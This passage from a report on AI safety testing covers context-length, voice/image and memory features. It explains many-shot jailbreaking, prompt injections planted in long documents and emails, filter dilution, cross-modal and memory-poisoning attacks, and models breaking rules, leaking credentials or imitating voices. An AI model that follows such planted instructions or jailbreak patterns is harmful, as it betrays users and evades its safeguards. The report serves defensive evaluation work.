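The EU Code comes closer to covering such theft. Signatories must consider risks beyond the four it specifies, and the European Commission's examples include privacy and the protection of personal data. But a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Theft from one user would not qualify. A weakness that exposed every user might be large enough, but a developer could argue that it is not specific to advanced models, since weaker models also follow injected instructions.

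Under the Code, a serious incident is also a ground for a new assessment. The incidents that developers must report include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include a large theft of personal data. An assessment after the incident may protect other users, but not the first victims.

Many companies that add features to AI products are outside these rules because they build on models that others trained. Notion, whose agent could be made to leak a client list, is one example. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

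Data protection law covers part of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and a review when that risk changes. Giving an assistant access to its users' email could well meet this condition. But the regulation does not specify tests for prompt injection, so a company could complete the assessment without running any.

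Developers do test for smaller harms even when no framework requires it. OpenAI notes that its safety work covers many harms below its threshold, and outside organisations looked for prompt injections in ChatGPT agent before its release. But a company can shorten or skip these tests without breaking a published commitment. Compliance with a frontier safety framework therefore does not show that anyone checked whether the feature leaks private data.

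### How strict the trigger should be

The argument against a strict trigger is that developers release changes often, and many changes leave most earlier results valid. If a team had to repeat its biological weapons tests after every minor interface change, it would have less time to test the change itself. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever, so it wanted automated evaluations that could keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check them. It also expected most deployments to need few new safeguards. Under the Code, signatories likewise need not repeat any part of an assessment that is still appropriate.

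Anthropic's reason for abandoning its three-month interval is the most direct evidence for this view, though it comes from a company describing its own workload. It also concerns only comprehensive assessments. A short automated test takes much less time, so Anthropic's experience is not evidence against running one for every feature.

The first argument for a stricter trigger is that words such as "material" and "significant" require the developer to estimate a feature's effect before running the test meant to measure it. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as a guess about the simulated bank's payment tool would have been if it were based on chat results.

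The break-in at Hugging Face shows a similar problem with monitoring. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. After this failure, OpenAI replaced case-by-case judgement with a fixed rule that training runs above a set level of capability must be monitored, which takes about 20% more computing power.

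The developer also has a reason to decide that no new evaluation is needed, because one can delay a launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the EU Code lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. But they must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot relax the criteria just before a release. The same reasoning supports deciding in advance what will trigger a new evaluation, and Measure 1.2 already gives developers a way to do so.

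The two positions are compatible if many changes trigger a short test but fewer trigger a full assessment. A team could run the short test whenever its map of the product gains an entry, such as a new source of outside content, kind of private data, action or store of information. It could also run one when an existing limit grows substantially, as with the longer context window. The short test would have to include prompt injection as well as harmful requests, or it would miss the thefts that the frameworks leave out.

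A full assessment would follow if the results got worse, or if the feature gave an agent the last property it lacked of the three in Meta's rule. In the example above, the longer window and the memory would each start with a short test. The browser would go straight to a full assessment because the product could then read untrusted pages, access stored facts about a user and send data out.

A short test will miss some attacks, particularly those that take a skilled person days to develop, so a good result is weak evidence of safety. The test is still useful because the team can run it without first predicting the feature's effect. When a team decides that old results are enough, it should write down which earlier test it relies on, how the product was set up at the time and why the new feature does not affect the result. A reviewer can check that reasoning against the map, but has nothing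 to check if the team records only that the change was not significant.

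## Testing a longer context window

A longer context window adds room for the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, but no tool or new kind of input. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words (1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words). According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows held about 4,000 tokens (a long essay) at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more (several novels) just over a year later.

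Tests on short prompts don't cover some situations that a longer context window makes possible. Suppose a lawyer who once pasted in a single contract clause can now upload a whole case file. The file includes letters from the other side, so the model reads much more text from people who may want to mislead it. The developer's instructions may now be 500 pages above the question rather than one. A user who wants to get around the model's safety training also has room for hundreds of examples of bad behaviour instead of a handful.

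### Many-shot jailbreaking

In April 2024, after warning other developers, Anthropic published an attack that exploits longer context windows. The attacker writes one long prompt containing an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. Models pick up patterns from examples in their prompts, an ability called in-context learning that also makes them useful for ordinary work. With enough examples, a model can follow the pattern and answer the real question despite its safety training.

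In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) varied the number, topic and layout of the examples, and the size of the model. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On questions about malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4. The examples did not have to match the topic of the final question as long as they were varied, and larger models tended to need fewer. On requests for help with things like violence and deception, the share of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts in the study.

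The effect followed a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of a harmful reply after n examples, and the left side is an average over many requests. C reflects the model's initial resistance, α how fast the examples reduce it, and K any resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds. The table illustrates the equation for a single request, using invented values (C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0).

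| Examples in the prompt | −log P | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The value in the middle column halves each time the number of examples quadruples, but the chance of a harmful reply stays tiny at first and then rises quickly. A tester who tried 50 prompts with four examples each would have a 71% chance of seeing no harmful replies. With 256 examples in each prompt, the tester would see about 27 harmful replies. A developer can detect the trend earlier by recording the model's probability of giving a harmful reply instead of counting harmful replies, then use the curve to estimate how long a prompt the attack needs.

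Safety training helped less than short tests would suggest. Both ordinary safety training and training on the attack raised the model's initial resistance, but neither reduced α, the rate at which further examples weakened it. In the invented case, doubling C to 20 would mean that an attacker needed 1,024 examples for the same 54% chance. That might be enough protection if only 256 examples fit in the window, but a window four times longer would fit all 1,024.

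Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better in one test. The attack with 205 examples succeeded on 61% of requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt reduced this only to 54%, but adding a warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how much such warnings would impair ordinary use.

Public evidence does not settle whether many-shot jailbreaking still works on the newest models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) covers larger but ageing models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its prompts for Claude averaged about 3,000 tokens, less than 2% of that model's window. Developers have had more than two years to add defences, and Anthropic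 had some in place when it published the attack. But the attack relies on an ability that developers want to keep, so a team extending a window should still test for it.

### Refusals in longer prompts

More recent models usually still refuse a harmful request buried in a long text if the request is stated outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 harmful requests, presenting each one alone and then inside 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from old books. On average, the share of safe responses fell only from 100% to 95%, but results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

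Results were much worse when the researchers split each request into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, and asked the model to put the information together. On average, 55% of responses were safe with no added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Most of the weakness was present before any text was added, and most of the further decline came by 16,000 tokens. These figures may overstate the models' safety, because a response counted as unsafe only if it got the top score for fulfilling the harmful request.

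The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can also affect its safety. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to 12% of the split requests at its lowest reasoning setting and to 63% at its highest. A developer that tests at the highest setting but releases the model at a lower one could greatly overestimate how often it responds safely.

Testers need to include harmless tasks at every context length to tell whether a model that refuses more often is being more careful or is confused. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on harmful and harmless tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so it may have been losing track of the task rather than becoming more careful. Grok 4 Fast's refusal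 rate on harmful tasks fell from about 80% to about 40% according to the paper's results, or 10% according to its summary. By that point, it could not complete the harmless tasks.

### Long documents and the filters that check them

Prompt injection is a particular concern because a long document gives an attacker more text in which to hide an instruction. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests this with instructions planted in scientific papers, CVs, code and email threads that range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A planted instruction might tell a model reviewing a paper to give it a high score. The most effective hand-written attack posed as a message from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser. It succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, averaged over the four tasks. Without any attack, the model gave the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time.

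Liu and colleagues also compared defences on their long documents and on three older sets of short tests, using Llama 3.1 8B. No more than 1% of attacks got past any of the three strongest defences in the short tests, but 91%, 78% and 45% did in the long documents. Length does not explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ and the long-document figures match the paper's results for a stronger attack. The researchers found an effect when they added only harmless text, but they could not identify its cause.

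*MINE* (2026) isolates the effect of length more cleanly. It expanded 694 short injection tests to about 4,000 words each, so every long test has a matching short version. A developer can do the same with its existing tests, which takes less work than writing new ones and makes the short and long results directly comparable.

Safety filters can fail at text lengths the model itself handles well. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 versions of safety filters on unsafe passages hidden in harmless Wikipedia text. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of unsafe passages that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard's share fell from 86% to almost zero, and the most robust filter's fell from 84% to 69%.

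To find out why, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage instead of harmless text. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with harmless text. Dilution was therefore a bigger problem than length. Splitting the input into chunks and checking each one improved results by 22% on average across six filters. But chunking is less promising against prompt injection. When Liu and colleagues tried it with injection detectors, they still had to choose between missed attacks and false alarms.

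### Long sessions

A context window can also fill up gradually over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) follows hostile conversations for up to 101 turns. On one starting prompt, 46% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses were safe at the end of a shorter experiment, compared with 28% at the end of the long one. After 30 to 40 turns, at least half of the simulated user's messages were harmless for much of the rest of the conversation, but the model's answers did not become correspondingly safer. This suggests that the earlier exchanges still influenced the model, although the experiment does not show that they were the only cause.

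For agents, more turns do not always mean more successful attacks. *AgentLAB* (2026) found that the number of turns mattered more than the number of times an attacker refined each message, but attacks that planted instructions in Qwen-3's tasks levelled off at about 90% success after three turns. In *AgentDyn* (2026), injections against GPT-4o worked best in tasks of about six steps, a peak that a test comparing only the shortest and longest tasks would have missed. The agent completed only 23.6% of tasks with more than ten steps, so it may have been failing at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

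A model can stop following rules from the start of a session even when nobody is attacking it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on rules given at the second turn, checking compliance between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. Over the same turns, it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules. The number of tokens predicted failures, but the number of turns did not, so a tester who counts only turns may miss the effect. These were formatting rules, and nobody has yet shown that compliance with a ban on revealing passwords declines at the same rate. But a team that checks only whether the agent performs required actions could miss prohibited ones.

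Many products also shorten a long history by replacing older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, followed rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full history was in view. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of cases on average, and two of them did so in 59%. In a check on five of the models, they never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but did so in 38% of cases when the summary left it out.

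Whether a model broke rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after summarising its own history in the main test, but in a separate test of company rules it broke them in 53% of cases when DeepSeek had written the summary. Chen used very short summaries, which made the loss of rules more likely. Rules in the system prompt stayed intact because the software did not summarise that part, and copying the other rules back in after each compaction reduced violations to zero. A test session therefore has to run long enough to trigger compaction and use the same summariser as the finished product.

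### What developers have published

Most of these studies tested contexts far shorter than a million tokens. Fu and colleagues went up to 64,000, and Gamage's sessions reached about 35,000, but Hadeliya and colleagues tested one model at 800,000. Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish for the rest of the range.

Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described windows of up to 10 million tokens, far longer than those of the models in the many-shot study. Anil and colleagues could not measure the power law on Google's models because Google did not give outsiders the necessary probabilities, so the study's main comparison left out the longest windows of the time.

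OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with a context window of about a million tokens, nearly eight times GPT-4o's 128,000. It published no system card, and a spokesperson explained in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". Some researchers accused the company of lowering its transparency standards. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports that when the model reached ChatGPT in May, OpenAI added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or "ways of interacting with the model".

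That reasoning leaves out the longer context window. The many-shot study had shown a year earlier that a longer prompt alone could defeat safety training, even if users interact with the model in the same way as before. OpenAI may have tested for this privately, but without a system card nobody outside the company could check.

Outside tests filled only part of the gap. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a red-teaming company, had found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, but SplxAI was not testing the effect of context length. In the study by Fu and colleagues, GPT-4.1's safe responses to openly stated requests fell from 100% to 91% at 16,000 tokens and stayed there at 64,000. Both lengths fit within GPT-4o's window, so these results do not show the effect of extending it. The test at 800,000 tokens went well beyond the old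 window, but it used GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the family.

Anthropic has also released models with million-token windows and publishes system cards with them. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists long-context reasoning among the model's strengths and covers safeguards, honesty and the safety of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Readers need to know the prompt lengths used in each test to judge a longer window from any such card, because an overall rating could rest mainly on short prompts.

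### Running a length sweep

The remedy is to repeat the same safety tests at several context lengths, up to the product's maximum. The procedure has five parts.

1. Choose lengths that grow by a constant factor. For a million-token window, these could be 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Keep each request the same and add only harmless text, so that a change in the result reflects the length.
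2. Move the hostile text around. Chen, Wu and Hu used five positions, from the very beginning to the very end. In Liu and colleagues' code reviews, attacks succeeded 53% of the time at the front and 87% at the end.
3. Run a separate many-shot test in which the number of examples grows with the prompt. If possible, record the probability of a harmful reply as well as the replies themselves.
4. Run long sessions with many turns, some hostile and some ordinary. Set rules early, include prohibitions, and continue past the point where the product summarises its history.
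5. Include harmless tasks at every length, and run the product's filters, system prompt and reasoning setting as they will be at release.

Running 100 requests at every combination of six lengths and five positions is expensive. It takes 3,000 runs and about 670 million tokens, three-quarters of them at the maximum length. A team can save money by testing fewer positions at that length, but cutting the number of requests is risky. Even with 100, a measured rate can be off by nearly ten percentage points, so a small dip between two lengths may be due to chance.

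The team should then plot the result at each length, because an average can hide the trend, as it does for two models in Fu and colleagues' study. The figures are the shares of safe responses when the researchers split each request into two fragments.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 57% | 67% | 69% | 64% |

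GPT-oss-120b has the better average, but it is much less safe at the longest length tested, and its safety is still declining as the context grows. A developer planning to extend the model's window to 256,000 tokens would have good reason to expect a further decline, though only a test at that length could confirm it.

If the results get worse beyond some length, the developer can check the input in chunks, repeat important rules later in the session or train the model on longer examples, then run the sweep again. It can also release a shorter window than the model supports. Anthropic said that limiting the window's length would be the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but it wanted a solution that let users keep the benefits of longer inputs.

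## Testing image, audio and video input and spoken output

Features that accept images, sound or video add new kinds of input, which researchers call modalities, and some products also answer aloud. A developer that adds one of these features usually already has many text-based safety tests. Recent studies have found that a model that refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request when a user speaks it or sends a photo of it, depending on the model and the type of harm.

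### Why refusals may not carry over from text

Safety training uses examples of requests the model should refuse, but most public training sets contain only text or text with images. A spoken request comes in a different form from any of these examples.

A user can also split a request between modalities. Suppose someone uploads a stranger's holiday photos and types, "When will their house be empty?" The photos alone are harmless, and a house-sitter might ask the same question. The model can detect a possible burglary only by processing the photos and the question together. A filter that checks only typed words is even less likely to detect it. Audio also contains information that a transcript leaves out, such as a child's voice or an angry tone.

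In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety carries over from one form of input to another. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including typed text, pictures of the key words, synthetic speech and combinations. They used no jailbreak techniques, and they counted only inputs that the model could describe correctly, so that a model did not look safe because it had misread a picture. They then gave MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open-weight model, extra safety training. The table shows its share of harmful answers.

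| Version of the model | Text only | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 62% | 50% | 61% |
| After safety training on text | 6% | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| After safety training on images with text | 6% | 14% | 17% | 25% |

Training on text helped in every column, so some of the safety carried over. But a developer that tested only typed requests would have measured 6% and missed the 40%. Training on images with text worked much better, even for speech, although the two training sets also differed in content and method.

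According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), existing filters often cannot process video or audio directly. A developer can transcribe speech and filter the transcript, but this discards tone and background sounds. The paper's own filter, which handles text, images, video and audio, scored 86.4% at detecting harmful prompts but only 72.9% at detecting harmful responses.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

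OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company tested a voice feature. GPT-4o processes text, images and sound in a single neural network, so it can respond to how a person speaks and can vary its own voice. OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

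| Phase | Red-teamers | State of the model | What they could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early version, still in development | Audio and text input, one exchange at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Early safeguards | Image input as well, and some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safeguards | Image output as well, in longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live conversation with audio and video, in the iPhone app |

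Starting early gave OpenAI time to fix the problems the red-teamers found, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into repeatable tests. But the red-teamers used an internal tool until the last phase, which was also the first to include video and real-time conversation.

OpenAI also reused its written tests by having a text-to-speech program read each request aloud to GPT-4o. A grader then checked the transcript of the answer. GPT-4o's answers were safe 99% of the time in text and 100% in audio. It also answered slightly more of the harmless requests in audio (91%) than in text (89%), so it was not safer in audio simply because it refused more.

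OpenAI pointed out several weaknesses in this method. Text-to-speech programs handle equations and code badly, so what looks like a model failure may be the program's fault. Synthetic speech may also lack the intonation, background noise and interruptions of real conversations. A transcript of the answer leaves out sound effects and changes of voice.

These weaknesses matter because the red-teamers saw the model become less safe when the audio was poor, noisy or echoing, and when someone interrupted it. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no failure rate. The near-perfect score applies to clear synthetic speech, and OpenAI published no equivalent score for speech with background noise.

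### Risks specific to voice

A model that can speak might imitate a real person, which would help fraudsters. GPT-4o occasionally did this by accident. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the red-teamer's. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, made with actors, and added a filter that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and about 5% in other languages.

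A model that accepts audio can also try to identify a speaker or guess their personal traits. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer questions about accents cautiously. OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the released one.

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 83% | 98% |
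| Identifies the source of a famous quotation when asked | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The released model still gave the wrong kind of response to about one in six questions about traits. For other risks, OpenAI relied on filters, including one that checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation for seriously harmful content and another that blocked music. For the first release, OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing.

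Some risks needed new experiments because the text results might not apply. OpenAI studied political persuasion with more than 3,800 participants and found that GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people. Spoken conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low, although the risk from text had narrowly reached medium. It had no comparable measurement of emotional attachment, but noticed testers saying things like "This is our last day together" to the model.

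OpenAI released GPT-4o's text output first. It had planned to open the voice mode to a small group of subscribers in late June 2024, but postponed that launch by a month. Red-teamers were still working in late June, so the original date would have left little time to act on their last findings. When OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, the voice mode was still in a "limited alpha", and red-teamers were still testing the version for outside developers.

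### What developers publish now

OpenAI had dealt with similar problems in 2023, when it added image input to GPT-4 and called the result GPT-4V. Testers reused old attacks by turning written jailbreaks into screenshots. They also looked for a harm that requires a picture by checking whether the model would identify people in photographs. Voice testers took the same two approaches a year later.

System cards now routinely include results for images. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on forbidden requests that combined text with a picture, in six categories. The share of safe answers ranged from 97.9% for hate to 99.5% for planning attacks, compared with 93.1% to 100% for the older o3 model. The new product was therefore about as safe as o3 on this test. OpenAI did not give results for the same requests in text alone, so readers cannot tell whether the pictures made either model less safe.

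OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI tested it on requests from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and on synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1's scores in four of the categories with those of the voice model it replaced. Higher scores are better.

| Category | Real users: old model | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: old model | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
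|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better than the old model on synthetic prompts testing emotional reliance, and slightly worse on real ones. OpenAI reports that the drop is not statistically significant, and adds that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous and that some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer. A team that ran only the synthetic test would have concluded that the new model had clearly improved.

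The comparison has two other limits. OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old model handled badly, which favours any replacement that makes different mistakes. OpenAI also transcribed the users' recordings before generating the answers, and does not make clear whether GPT-Live-1 received the sound or only the transcript. If the model received only the transcript, the test did not cover tone or noise. OpenAI's red-teamers tried disturbed audio and childlike voices over three rounds, but the system card gives no figures for those tests.

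The release was also much faster than in 2024. Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026) reports that GPT-Live began rolling out worldwide on the day of its launch, replacing a voice mode that had 150 million weekly users. In November, OpenAI let other developers build the next version into their own apps and customer service systems, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Those developers cannot assume that test results from ChatGPT apply to their products, because ChatGPT has its own filters.

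Other companies publish less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a system that handles live audio and video, lists the kinds of safety test the company ran but gives no safety scores. For the most severe risks, the company relies on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model that did not reach its danger levels. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, but a less capable model may still be worse at refusing harmful spoken requests.

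A published score can also come from a very narrow test. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports that its model refused all 520 harmful spoken requests. But the requests were direct and used a synthetic voice, and the developers had trained the model on spoken safety examples. Even this is more than most developers report. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 speech models and found documented safety tests for only 11.

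### Independent tests of recent models

Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that it is not limited to small models like MiniCPM-o. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests in a single modality, 19.8% in two, and 27.5% when a request combined text and sound with an image or video. The rates for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro rose much less, from 7.3% to 9.3% and 11.3%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a newer model handles mixed input as safely as an older one, even if they score almost the same on single-modality requests.

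Adding an image does not always make an attack more effective. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models on 363 attacks, each written once as text and once as text with an image. Human raters judged the answers at least mildly harmful in 26.0% of ratings for text and 24.4% for text with an image. An earlier study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), also found that images made answers less harmful on average, contrary to its researchers' expectations. These results may differ from Pan's because the written attacks already used tricks such as role play, so the images had less to add.

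OpenAI's models changed between generations in a way the averages don't show. In English, text attacks succeeded in 30.1% of ratings for GPT-4o and 17.7% for GPT-5. With images, the rate rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. Stricter or more lenient raters would probably have moved both rates in the same direction, so the results suggest that GPT-5 became safer against text attacks but less safe against attacks with images, which text-only testing would have missed.

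Speech can also weaken one kind of safety without weakening another. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to the same requests in text and speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of openly harmful English requests in text and 92.1% in clear speech. But when a request contained a credential, such as an account number or an access key, the model repeated or passed on the credential in 23.9% of cases in text and 81.2% in speech with varied voices and background sounds. Not every case would harm someone, since a user may want to hear a number read back. Still, a test that measured only refusals would have missed this loss of protection.

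Wang and colleagues also tested dangers that can be detected only from the sound. In one test, a child's voice asked for instructions suitable for an adult, such as how to use a power drill. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account in 39.5% of cases, and GPT-4o's audio model never did. When the researchers instead wrote "The speaker is a child" next to the request, the best of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually recognise the child's voice when asked about it directly, so the main problem was their failure to act on it.

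Most of these recordings were synthetic, whereas Savoldi and colleagues used real voices in five languages. Across eight models, 5.1% of answers in English were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages. The commercial models did best, with at most 3.1% unsafe answers overall. But 9.9% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 were safe only because the model had misunderstood the request. Better speech recognition could make some of those answers harmful.

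The researchers also attached silence or background noise to harmful typed requests, leaving the words unchanged. For Voxtral, an open-weight model, this raised the share of harmful or borderline answers by up to 20 percentage points. Switching on the microphone could therefore change how a model responds to text.

### Running the tests in a new modality

A team can begin with its existing tests. It should run each request as text, as an image and as speech, with the same wording, so that any difference in the results comes from the format. It also needs to check that the model understood the input, as Pan and colleagues did, and count misunderstandings separately from refusals.

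Synthetic speech is good enough for most of this work, if the team checks a sample against real voices. When Wang and colleagues replaced synthetic recordings with human ones in four tests, average scores changed by only about three percentage points. But the human speakers read the same scripts, so the comparison does not cover the rambling and interruptions of real calls. The team should add those, along with noise, echoes, different accents and every language the product supports. Recording real voices takes more care than writing prompts, since people may not want strangers to hear them reading harmful requests. In Savoldi and colleagues' study, only half of the volunteers agreed to have their recordings published.

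The translated tests will not cover harms that need a picture or a voice, so the team has to write new tests. Image harms include identifying a stranger or working out where someone lives. Audio harms include imitating a voice, guessing private traits, missing signs that the speaker is a child, and discussing a medical problem when other people can be heard nearby. Testing for emotional attachment requires long conversations, ideally with real users, because GPT-Live's results on short synthetic prompts conflicted with its results on real conversations.

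To test mixed inputs, a team can copy the three arrangements Ford and colleagues used: harmful text with a harmless image, text written inside an image, and a harmful image with a harmless caption. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection of 47,524 ready-made attacks that combine text and images. In audio, a second voice in the background can carry an instruction that the user never gave, which is a form of prompt injection. An agent that reads a screen can likewise encounter hidden instructions, and it needs its own tests.

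As with long contexts, the team should include a harmless version of each test. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,196 pairs of safe and unsafe scenes with pictures, sound and speech. Models often raised false alarms about safe scenes because they reacted to one worrying detail.

Finally, the team has to test the filters on both input and output. OpenAI's 2024 filter for erotic and violent speech checked only the user's words, so it could miss a violent answer to an innocent-sounding request. The more general filter checked both the request and the answer, but it worked from transcripts and blocked only the most serious categories. Testers can send the filter a harmful request in each modality, then a harmless request with a harmful answer, and record which ones it catches.

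Spoken output also creates a timing problem. A text product can hold back an answer until a filter has checked all of it, but a live voice product starts speaking before the answer is complete. GPT-Live's filters can interrupt the model or end the call. The team should therefore measure how often the filter stops a harmful answer and how many seconds of it the user hears first.

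## Testing memory

A tester can check a long prompt or a spoken request within a single conversation. To test memory, the tester has to plant something in one session and look for its effects in another, perhaps with many ordinary sessions in between.

### How product memory works

Assistants usually store memories as text. If a user mentions being vegetarian, the assistant can save a note and use it weeks later when suggesting recipes. Saving the note does not change the model. In the simplest design, which *PersistBench* (2026) describes as increasingly common, the product adds the saved notes to the model's instructions at the start of every conversation.

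Other products search past conversations or saved notes and give the model only the closest matches to the user's request. An early version of Claude's memory, which Willison discussed on his blog, began each conversation with no information from earlier ones.

Agents that work on a computer often keep their memory in files. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw, a personal agent, keeps text files about its user, its own instructions and each day's events, and edits them as it works. It loads some of these files into every session and searches the others as needed. A false line in an old daily note may never be read again, but it can affect everything the agent does if it is in a file that is always loaded.

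Products also differ in when they write to memory. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended, but since August 2026 it has added to its memory during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this removes a pause in which a user might have decided the exchange was not worth keeping. Test results from the old version may also no longer apply.

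### Why one injection can last

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the claim as a preference and forward every future invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

The security experts Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that "Stateful systems can't forget attacks". If the user later investigates a leaked invoice, the conversation where it leaked will contain no hostile email. The user would have to find the false note and work out which of many earlier sessions produced it. Erasing the whole memory would remove the note, but also everything useful.

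A planted memory can also stay inactive until a particular subject comes up. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a single email plants an instruction that takes effect only when the user discusses something sensitive. A team that tested the later sessions only with recipe and travel questions would miss such an attack.

### Attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed his report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security issue.

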